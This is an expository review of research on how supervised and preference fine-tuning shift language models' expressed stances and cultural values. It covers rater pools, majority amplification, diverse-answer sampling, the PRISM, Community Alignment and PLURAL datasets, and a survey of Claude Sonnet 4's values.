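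The outcome also depends on the starting model. Suppose it gives A only 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying those odds by 58 raises A to about 37 per cent, so the model still usually gives the answer that most raters rejected. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this happens even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. If the starting model never gives a particular answer, no finite reward can make the tuned model give it.

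Actual training can differ a lot from this ideal. Developers often stop before the model has moved as far as the formula implies. Preference datasets also commonly contain only one judgement per pair, a problem that *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes. The recorded majority for that pair is then 100 per cent, so the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and a model that could fit every pair separately would overfit at any value of β. A reward model that scores thousands of similar pairs with the same weights is less likely to overfit in this way, because it is trained on conflicting judgements about similar answers.

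Raters sometimes disagree because of mistakes rather than conflicting values. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37 per cent for HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, and note that much of this is probably random error. Training that favours the majority removes mistakes when some raters have misread an answer, but the same mathematics removes a minority's opinion when raters disagree about an issue such as abortion.

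Training can amplify a value in this way only if the compared answers differ in that value. Suppose raters see two answers about abortion, both neutral, and 60 per cent choose the clearer one. Training then makes the model's answers clearer but shouldn't change its stance. If raters instead see opposing stances and split evenly between them, the reward gap is zero, and since exp(0) = 1, the model keeps whatever stance it started with.

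Developers could also choose a training objective that separates the two functions of the KL penalty, which are to keep the tuned model near the starting model and to keep its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues give each function its own setting. With the variety setting at 1, if 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B and the starting model gives each equally often, the tuned model gives A 60 per cent of the time. In their experiments, a compromise between this and the standard method worked best, because text quality fell when they pushed variety too far.

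### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four base models and tracked how the opinions in their answers changed during training. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion, the death penalty and family. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chat models.

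The models answered each question five times in their own words, so the results don't depend on whether a base model can handle lettered options. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's 50 questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent of them.

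The SFT experiments compared two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains about 52,000 examples written by an earlier OpenAI model. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of that increase came in the first 9 per cent of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but it raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

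The differences match the contents of the datasets. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples supported the topic in question. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced discussions.

The people who compiled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration. This is good evidence that SFT can set a model's stances as a side effect, before any preference fine-tuning.

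Preference fine-tuning could still have contributed indirectly. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. If that training made GPT-3.5 cautious about politics, a new model trained to imitate its answers can acquire the same caution through SFT alone. An experiment on the new model would correctly attribute the change to SFT, even though raters' judgements about an older model were the original cause.

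### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm developers have used most often for RLHF. SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, uses pairs of compared answers, as DPO does, but its formula leaves out the starting model and aims for a fixed margin between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The team used two public datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, in which an AI model rated the answers.

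The table shows how the probability of each stance changed after training on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | Method | Neutral | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | −0.13 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | −0.10 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | −0.10 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | −0.12 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | −0.17 | +0.18 | −0.01 |
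| Climate action | PPO | −0.18 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | DPO | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Climate action | SimPO | −0.24 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the changes from preference fine-tuning "minimal". That description fits PPO on abortion, but not the results on climate action, where SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, which is more than the 0.15 change from Alpaca that the researchers treat as a real effect. The largest change from preference fine-tuning was still smaller than the 0.38 from SFT on WildChat, so SFT mattered more in these experiments, but preference fine-tuning also changed the models' stances.

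Neutral answers became less likely in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost probability went to support. With DPO, it went to both support and opposition, and more went to opposition on two of the three topics. A shared shift like this is what we would expect if preference fine-tuning pushed models in a particular direction, though here the direction depends partly on the algorithm.

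The researchers suspected that preference fine-tuning had a limited effect because the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets usually took similar stances and differed more in length, tone and style. To check, they estimated the stance of each answer and found only a small difference in most pairs. The formula predicts little change in this case.

### Pairs that disagree about values

To see what happens when the answers do conflict, Bhatia and colleagues built their own preference data. For 9,453 prompts, they had a large Qwen model write one answer that supported a given position and one that opposed it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. The table shows how much more probable the preferred stance became in the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat:

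| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO turned a mostly neutral model into one that nearly always took a side on abortion, and which side it took depended only on the labels. Preference fine-tuning can therefore change a model's expressed values if the responses in each training pair express different values.

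The researchers also conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leaned toward and moves the model only partway toward other stances. Their immigration results fit this claim, but on six of the 11 topics the model moved further when opposition was the preferred stance than when support was. On the death penalty, it moved 0.81 toward opposition and 0.30 toward support. A model that already supports something has less room to move toward support, which complicates the comparison, but the claim doesn't hold as a general rule.

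The contrast between DPO and PPO is harder to explain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty. But DPO and PPO have the same theoretical optimum for the same β, and PPO had the smaller β in these runs (0.05, against 0.1 for DPO), so in theory it should have moved the model further. The runs more likely ended at different distances from the optimum. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so each DPO update could change the model much more. It was reasonable to follow published recommendations for each method, but with such different learning rates, the comparison can't show that one objective preserves values better than another.

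A smaller β also made DPO change the model less, although the formula predicts a larger change. This is another sign that training stopped well short of the ideal result.

PPO's stability also disappears when the starting model has been through SFT on Alpaca instead of WildChat. When opposing answers were preferred, PPO raised opposition on all 11 topics, by between 0.16 and 0.54, and by more than DPO did on eight of them. The published tables give identical changes for Llama and Qwen, down to the last digit, so at least one set must be a mistake. Whichever model the figures belong to, they conflict with the conclusion that PPO largely preserves what SFT taught.

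### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Bhatia and colleagues used completely one-sided artificial data. Real judges disagree, and the formula predicts that preference fine-tuning will exaggerate any majority among them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling the size of the majority.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, to compare three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. It included only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. Half of the questions were used for training, each in 25 rewordings, and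 the other half only for testing.

For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several of a model's answers to the same question. In this experiment, the model wrote eight answers each time and earned a reward for those that matched a target. The target was the first group's answer with probability p, the first group's share of the mixture, and the other group's answer otherwise. This GRPO stage therefore trained the model with a reward for matching an answer rather than with a judge's comparison of two answers.

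All paths began with SFT because the base models could not do the task. Before SFT, they chose the first option on at least 95 per cent of the questions, whatever it was. The experiment therefore can't show what opinions the models had picked up in pretraining. In most comparisons, every stage before the last used a 50–50 mixture so that the last stage started from a roughly neutral model.

Liu and colleagues count how many of the model's answers match each group's most common answer. With n₁ matches for the first group and n₂ for the second, the agreement score is

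Agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model agrees equally with both groups. The amplification score is then the amount by which the model's imbalance exceeds the imbalance in its training data:

Amplification = Agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

Amplification = p − Agreement, if p is below 0.5

Suppose 70 per cent of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 test questions, the model gives the usual Democratic answer 88 times, the Republican one 10 times and another answer twice. Its agreement score is 88/98, or 0.90, and its amplification score is 0.20. A model that had learned the mixture exactly would have an amplification score of 0, and one that had stayed neutral would score −0.20.

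The table shows the published amplification scores, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. Across the unequal mixtures from 10 to 90 per cent, the highest possible average is 25, and a model that always stayed neutral would average −25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
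| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, all five paths made the models more one-sided than the data. On new questions, the models were less one-sided than the data but still leaned toward the majority group, so training on some opinions affected others. The effect carried over least for education.

SFT amplified the majority almost as much as DPO did, even though nothing in SFT raises probabilities to the 10th power. The scoring method explains much of this. The agreement score counts only the most probable answer, so a model that perfectly learned a 70–30 mixture would score 1, even though it would give the majority answer a probability of only 70 per cent on every question.

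Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis using the full probabilities. Amplification fell on every path, most of all for SFT. They also measured confidence on a scale from 0, where all options are equally likely, to 1, where one option has all the probability. After training on a 50–50 mixture, confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone and about 0.7 when DPO followed. The two models could have the same agreement score, but the DPO model gave other answers much less probability. The difference in confidence is much closer to what the formula predicts than the similar scores in the table suggest.

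In a separate set of runs, Liu and colleagues trained the models to write a short chain of reasoning before answering. This made a large difference. The models still leaned toward the majority group, but their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the training data. Many current assistants reason before answering, so they may exaggerate majorities less than the main results imply.

### Why paths ending in GRPO amplify least

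GRPO takes the reward of each of the model's eight answers, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight answers are the same, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

GRPO learns by comparing the eight answers the model gives to a question, and those answers are more likely to be identical when the model is already confident. If the model gives the two groups' answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, all eight will be the same about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent if it gives one of them 98 per cent of the time. DPO makes models confident even on a balanced mixture, so a GRPO stage that follows it often has no differences to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why DPO followed by GRPO amplifies least. When DPO comes last,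 amplification stays high. DPO doesn't need varied answers from the model, because the training data supply both answers in each pair.

The low score is not evidence that GRPO represents minorities fairly. If this explanation is right, the model ends up near the training mixture because it runs out of varied answers to learn from, not because the method is designed to produce the right proportions. The result also varies by model. When GRPO directly followed SFT, amplification was 1 to 4 points for Qwen but 8 to 15 for Llama and OLMo.

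### Balanced data and an existing lean

Most of these comparisons began the last stage with a neutral model, but a developer may well start from a model that already leans one way. Liu and colleagues therefore used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ran from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version on every mixture.

A second round of SFT removed any lean, with all 11 versions agreeing equally with the two parties at some mixture between 40 and 60 per cent. But DPO on a balanced mixture left the versions close to where they had started. Bringing a strongly partisan version back to the middle with DPO required data with a clear majority of answers from the other party.

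Under the formulas for SFT and DPO, balanced data have different effects. SFT fits the proportions in its data, so balanced data pull the model toward balance wherever it starts. DPO adjusts the model's starting odds, and evenly split judgements multiply those odds by 1, so the model keeps its original leaning. With β = 0.1, a model with starting odds of 95 to 5 for one answer would become neutral only if about 57 per cent of the judgements went against that answer. With starting odds of a million to one, the figure would be about 80 per cent.

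Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were even worse at removing a lean. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo never reached equal agreement on any mixture, even one made up entirely of the other party's answers. This path exaggerated its training data least, but it was also the least effective at overriding what the model had learned before.

The DPO result implies that if pretraining and SFT leave a model with broadly Western answers, collecting preference judgements equally from people all over the world may not change them. When equal numbers of raters disagree, their judgements cancel out. Preference fine-tuning would then have neither caused the Western lean nor corrected it.

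### From American opinions to cultural dimensions

Neither set of experiments scored its models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, Hofstede's dimensions or Schwartz's values, so they give evidence about how training changes opinions in general. Some of the topics are related to the Inglehart–Welzel map, where greater acceptance of abortion counts toward secular-rational values. In Bhatia and colleagues' test with UltraFeedback, all three preference methods slightly increased support for abortion, but DPO increased opposition by almost as much. The model's overall position on the map would also depend on its answers to the other questions.

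Liu and colleagues' groups are all American. Religion is central both to the division between evangelical Protestants and everyone else and to the map's vertical axis. But a model that moved from evangelicals' answers to those of other Americans could still be far from Sweden, because the United States as a whole is much more traditional. The choice of questions also exaggerates the differences between the groups. On many questions, Democrats and Republicans had similar spreads of answers and differed only in which answer was most common.

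In their main runs, Liu and colleagues also trained models only on opinion questions, while ordinary preference data consist mostly of other requests. When they mixed in general knowledge and science questions, amplification persisted on all five paths. They also found amplification when they started from models that had already gone through instruction tuning.

All the models in both studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The best evidence that SFT also matters in large commercial models comes from interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind. They found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised them, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other developers' models or for future versions of Gemini. Safety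 properties also aren't cultural values, but the finding makes it less likely that SFT plays a large role only in small models.

### Leans that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a model on another model's answers, and Liu and colleagues found that this can transfer opinions even when the answers contain none. They took versions of Llama 3.1 8B that leaned toward opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers to each test separately.

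On the opinion questions, the smaller models that had learned from a Democratic-leaning teacher agreed with Democrats more than those that had learned from a Republican-leaning teacher did. The other pairs of groups showed the same pattern. It held for all three tests, including the mathematics problems, and for all three smaller models, even though two of them came from different developers than the teacher.

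Chinese and American chat models may be similar because developers in both countries train on answers from the same few assistants. Their models could then share a lean that neither country's raters chose. The experiment shows that this kind of transfer is possible between small models with deliberately strong leans. Finding out whether it has happened between commercial models would require knowing which models' answers went into their training data.

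## What preference data and written principles contain

Preference fine-tuning changes a model's stances most when the compared answers take opposite sides. Its effect on a commercial model therefore depends on who judges the answers in the developer's data, which answers they see, and what written rules guide or replace their judgement.

### Who judges

OpenAI published more than most developers about the raters for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing website Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare. They had to consider helpfulness, truthfulness and possible harm, such as biased or toxic language.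 Over 96 per cent of the data was in English.

According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, 53 per cent of InstructGPT's raters were in South-East Asia and 17 per cent in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had a university degree. Yet GPT-3.5-turbo, a later model, was nearest to Sweden on Tao and colleagues' map. If raters simply passed on the values of their home countries, the models that followed InstructGPT should lean toward South-East Asia.

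The mismatch has several possible explanations. The contractors applied OpenAI's criteria, and OpenAI chose these contractors partly because their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. Young graduates who do online work in English may also have different values from most people in their country. And OpenAI may have used other raters for later models. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information for GPT-4 or its successors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that users in 193 countries can now rate ChatGPT's answers, but this doesn't show which ratings OpenAI trains on.

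The screening seems to have made little difference on ordinary requests. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same companies without a screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as strongly as the screened raters did. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the screened raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the raters in the training set. But most of the requests were for tasks such as brainstorming and writing, so this agreement is weak evidence of how the raters would have judged answers about religion or divorce.

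Other early rater pools were also small or unrepresentative. The raters for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 28 of the 115 raters made most of the judgements.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to include more people in preference data. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good, because they wanted the participants' own opinions.

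PRISM is still far from representative of the world's population. All the participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they skew White, Western and educated. The American and British samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but including them gave those two countries more than 40 per cent of the participants. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine participants came from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

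### What people choose when the answers differ

Even a representative group of judges can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied how much this restricts preference data. They used the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States.

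The survey used 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom," each with four short answers. Two answers took opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For 70 per cent of the requests, the dimension was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. The rest concerned gender roles or Hofstede's individualism. Each participant saw 20 requests, in the main language of their country or, for half of the Indian participants, in English.

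Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. A person's position on each axis is their average score. In all five countries, people clustered around the balanced midpoint, but many were in each of the four quadrants. The countries' distributions were very similar on these requests, which included travel tips and wedding toasts, although the same axes separate countries on questions about God and abortion.

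Some of the scatter must be noise, because each person's position depends on only a few choices. A participant saw about 14 requests on the two axes, or about seven per axis if they were split evenly. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time, so an average American has about three choices per axis. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would land strictly inside any given quadrant about 14 per cent of the time. The chart therefore can't show how many people hold consistently traditional values and how many just liked a traditional answer or two.

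### What 21 models write

Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, which answered freely. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, and whether it was more self-expressive, than the balanced answer from the survey. On the survey's hand-labelled answers, it was right 80 to 84 per cent of the time for secular-rational values and 88 to 91 per cent for self-expression values. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the quadrant for both secular-rational and self-expression values.

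The researchers report that the models match only 41 per cent of human preference scores. They got this figure by taking the lowest model score on each axis and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It is therefore the share of people who were in the models' part of the chart, and doesn't show how many of the models' answers people liked.

The figure is probably too low. The default Llama answer usually counted as secular-rational or self-expressive, so leaving it out removes many cases where people agreed with the models. When Zhang and colleagues put it back, people's scores shifted toward self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational. This measure is also imperfect, because people then often had two self-expression answers to choose from and only one survival answer. People chose the default least often in India, at 35 per cent of the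 time, compared with 45 per cent in Brazil, 51 in France and 53 in Italy.

The comparison also may make the models look more extreme than they are. A model that is always slightly more secular than the balanced answer scores 1 on every request, the same as a model that rejects religion outright. A model's score also averages far more requests than a person's, so it would vary less even if the model chose answers as people do. The evidence for the direction of the lean is stronger, because the lean appeared in nearly all the models, on ordinary requests rather than a questionnaire.

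The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival answers. When asked in English for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer emphasised free access, accuracy and saving time. A "survival" answer here means one with more practical priorities, which is very different from the distrust of outsiders that the WVS associates with that end of the axis.

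### Answers that raters never see

To collect preference data, developers usually sample several answers to the same request independently, from one model or from several. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the four-answer sets a rater would see with this method, only 15 per cent contained a traditional answer and only 30 per cent contained a survival answer, averaged over the models.

If every request were alike, the chance of getting at least one traditional answer in a set of four would be

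1 − (1 − q)⁴

where q is the share of the model's answers that are traditional. A coverage of 15 per cent corresponds to q of about 4 per cent, and 30 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. A rater who always preferred the traditional answer could express this preference in about one set out of seven. In the other sets, the rater would have to choose on some other ground, such as clarity or length.

This can create a feedback loop. A model that rarely gives traditional answers produces preference data with few of them, and training on these data does little to change how it answers. If its answers then serve as candidates for the next round, the shortage persists regardless of who the raters are. Zhang and colleagues tested only single rounds of training, so they did not observe the whole loop.

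Raising the temperature doesn't reliably produce answers that express different values, because differently worded answers can still express the same ones. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, all four answers began with "Of course!" and included a question about what was on the user's mind.

Their remedy was to have one model write all four answers together, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. On procrastination, GPT-4o now offered a friendly chat, a talk about the unfinished task, a suggestion to work for just five minutes, and a defence of slowing down. Coverage rose to 60 per cent for traditional answers and 53 per cent for survival answers, although the instruction named neither,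 so the models could write such answers but seldom did by default.

### Tuning toward each pole

Zhang and colleagues then tested what models could learn from each kind of data. They took 5,463 opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and diverse answers from Llama. GPT-4o rated the answers with a single aim, such as always preferring the most traditional one. The researchers did this for each of the four poles and trained two Llama chat models on the results.

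The table shows the tuned 8-billion-parameter model's win rates on 608 new messages. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the tuned model's answer closer to the target pole than the original model's answer. A win rate of 50 means no change. DPO and GRPO were each applied after SFT.

| Target pole | Method | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Diverse answers, one model |
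|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | SFT | 51 | 50 | 57 |
| Secular-rational | DPO | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Secular-rational | GRPO | 52 | 50 | 64 |
| Traditional | SFT | 50 | 56 | 70 |
| Traditional | DPO | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Traditional | GRPO | 51 | 58 | 83 |
| Self-expression | SFT | 57 | 52 | 77 |
| Self-expression | DPO | 68 | 63 | 96 |
| Self-expression | GRPO | 57 | 54 | 88 |
| Survival | SFT | 47 | 61 | 74 |
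| Survival | DPO | 51 | 62 | 81 |
| Survival | GRPO | 49 | 65 | 80 |

With diverse answers, DPO moved the smaller model toward whichever pole the judge favoured. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with win rates from 64 to 87 per cent. DPO also moved the smaller model further toward all four poles than SFT alone did. These results are good evidence that preference fine-tuning has no built-in pull toward secular or self-expression values, since DPO can also make a model more traditional.

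Ordinary answers gave much weaker results, even when they came from 21 different models. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as close to chance, which is fair for the traditional and secular-rational poles but not for self-expression, where the smaller model reached a win rate of 68 per cent after training on Llama's own ordinary answers. The same model hardly moved toward survival, so such data might reinforce an existing lean more easily than reverse it. This pattern may not be general, because the difference disappeared with the answers from 21 models and was negligible in the larger Llama (59 and 58 per cent).

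The DPO rows are the fairest comparison because they all used the same penalty setting, β = 0.05. For GRPO, the researchers used β = 0.4 in nearly all the smaller model's runs on ordinary answers, but 0.1 in its runs on diverse ones. They raised β because some models had started refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. The stronger penalty explains part of the gap in the smaller model's GRPO rows.

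These experiments show the effect of consistent judges, but actual raters disagree with each other. GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, so a model could win by learning GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer. This doesn't undermine the comparison between datasets, because they all had the same judge. But a win rate measures only whether the answers became more traditional than before, and none of these models answered the WVS questions that would place them on the map.

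All the candidate answers came from chat models that had already gone through post-training. Ordinary preference data can therefore preserve a lean from earlier training stages, but the study can't show which stage produced it because it included no answers from base models.

### A larger pool of raters

Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. Raters chose among three diverse answers and one default answer to the first message in each conversation, and among four diverse answers to each later message. They were instructed to follow their own opinions rather than guess what the company wanted.

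| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

The raters came from the same five countries as the survey, but they were less representative than its participants. They all needed some English to read the instructions. About 82 per cent of the Indian raters had at least a first university degree, and 69 per cent were men. Among the Americans, 33 per cent described themselves as left-leaning and 17 per cent as right-leaning. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers could select 2,215 raters who roughly matched their countries on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education as well.

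More educated people tend to give more secular and self-expressive answers on the Inglehart–Welzel axes. A developer could therefore recruit equally from every country and still get raters whose values lean the same way, if most of those raters were highly educated.

### Preference data made from surveys

Agarwal and colleagues built their preference data from the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries had given to the Integrated Values Surveys, so they did not have to recruit raters. They chose 100 people per country to match its mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits. For each person and question group, a language model wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with one answer that fitted the person's survey responses and one that opposed them. A second step lengthened the answers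 to match a typical chatbot's. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred answer advises against it.

The researchers count about 500,000 such items in the resulting dataset, PLURAL, but multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups and five requests gives 410,000. The compared answers conflict by design, so the data contain the disagreements that ordinary sampling leaves out.

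To test it, they used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They scored the copies on the nine cultural dimensions of GLOBE, a study that used surveys of middle managers to score 62 societies. Each copy answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini rated the answers from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. Training reduced the average error against the target country's scores by between 15.7 per cent, for Japan, and 27.7 per cent, for India. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3 per cent.

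Evaluators from three of the countries also compared pairs of answers from the original and trained models and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They picked the trained model's answer 72 per cent of the time in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, where the result was not significantly above chance. The researchers had selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would be less visible in ordinary use.

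The five models trained with DPO nevertheless ended up close together. The countries' profiles are 0.494 points apart on average, but the models' profiles were only 0.089 apart, or 18 per cent of the real spread. SFT on the preferred answers kept 23 per cent of the spread after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. DPO had only one pass, so its 18 per cent is best compared with SFT's 23 per cent. Both methods lost most of the differences between countries.

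Much of the improvement may therefore be a shift that all five models shared. The Indian model's error fell by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943, which is about four times the average distance between the trained models. A model trained on Brazilian or Japanese answers would probably also have come closer to India than the original Llama was. The researchers did not compare each country's model with models trained on other countries' answers, which would have shown how much of the gain was specific to each country.

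Some values also barely changed. On average, the models came no closer to their countries' values on gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because existing safety training works against less egalitarian answers. If so, earlier post-training can limit how far new preference data move a model, at least on some subjects.

GLOBE scores also reduce each country to an average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model can match a country's average while misrepresenting the people in it. Suppose a country has two equal groups, and option A is chosen by 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50 per cent. Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate whose views count from how a model should handle disagreement (cover the main views, adopt one on request,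 or reproduce their frequencies). The models trained on PLURAL are trained to match a national average, but the dataset records individuals, so it could be used for other aims.

### When written principles replace raters

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a document of written principles. In the original method, known as constitutional AI, a model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model also uses them to judge which of two answers is better. The principles can therefore affect both SFT and preference fine-tuning. They draw on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and one principle is to choose the least discriminatory response.

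In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave 55 WVS questions to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and compared its answers with average answers from 90 countries. He chose questions on which countries differ most, such as those on homosexuality, religion and military rule. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States ranked fourteenth (0.77) and Libya last (0.28). On a version of the Inglehart–Welzel axes built from the available questions, Claude scored moderately high on secular-rational values and slightly above Denmark, the highest-scoring country, on self-expression.

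On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude's answer was outside the range of national averages across 90 countries. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. But a country averages 10 only if every respondent answers 10, so the many people in the most accepting countries who give that answer would also be outside the range. The result shows that Claude answers like a person with firm liberal views.

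Pourdavood suggests that the constitution produces these extreme answers. A rule such as "least discriminatory" has no stopping point, so a model that applies it consistently will reach the end of the scale. He contrasts this with RLHF, which he thinks pulls a model toward the middle of its raters' opinions. His explanation of the extreme answers is plausible, because a judge that follows a rule will favour the same side every time, even where human raters would split. The contrast with RLHF is weaker, because RLHF can exaggerate a modest majority among raters.

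The study can't settle whether the constitution is responsible, as Pourdavood acknowledges, because it includes no base model and no model from another developer. When he removed the system prompt, the standing instruction that told Claude to complete a survey, refusals rose from 15 to 44 per cent, but the answers Claude still gave were nearly identical. This shows that the survey instruction didn't create the values. Removing it doesn't remove the effects of the constitution, which remain in the model's weights together with those of pretraining and human feedback. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar answers, which we would also expect if the two models shared most of their training data.

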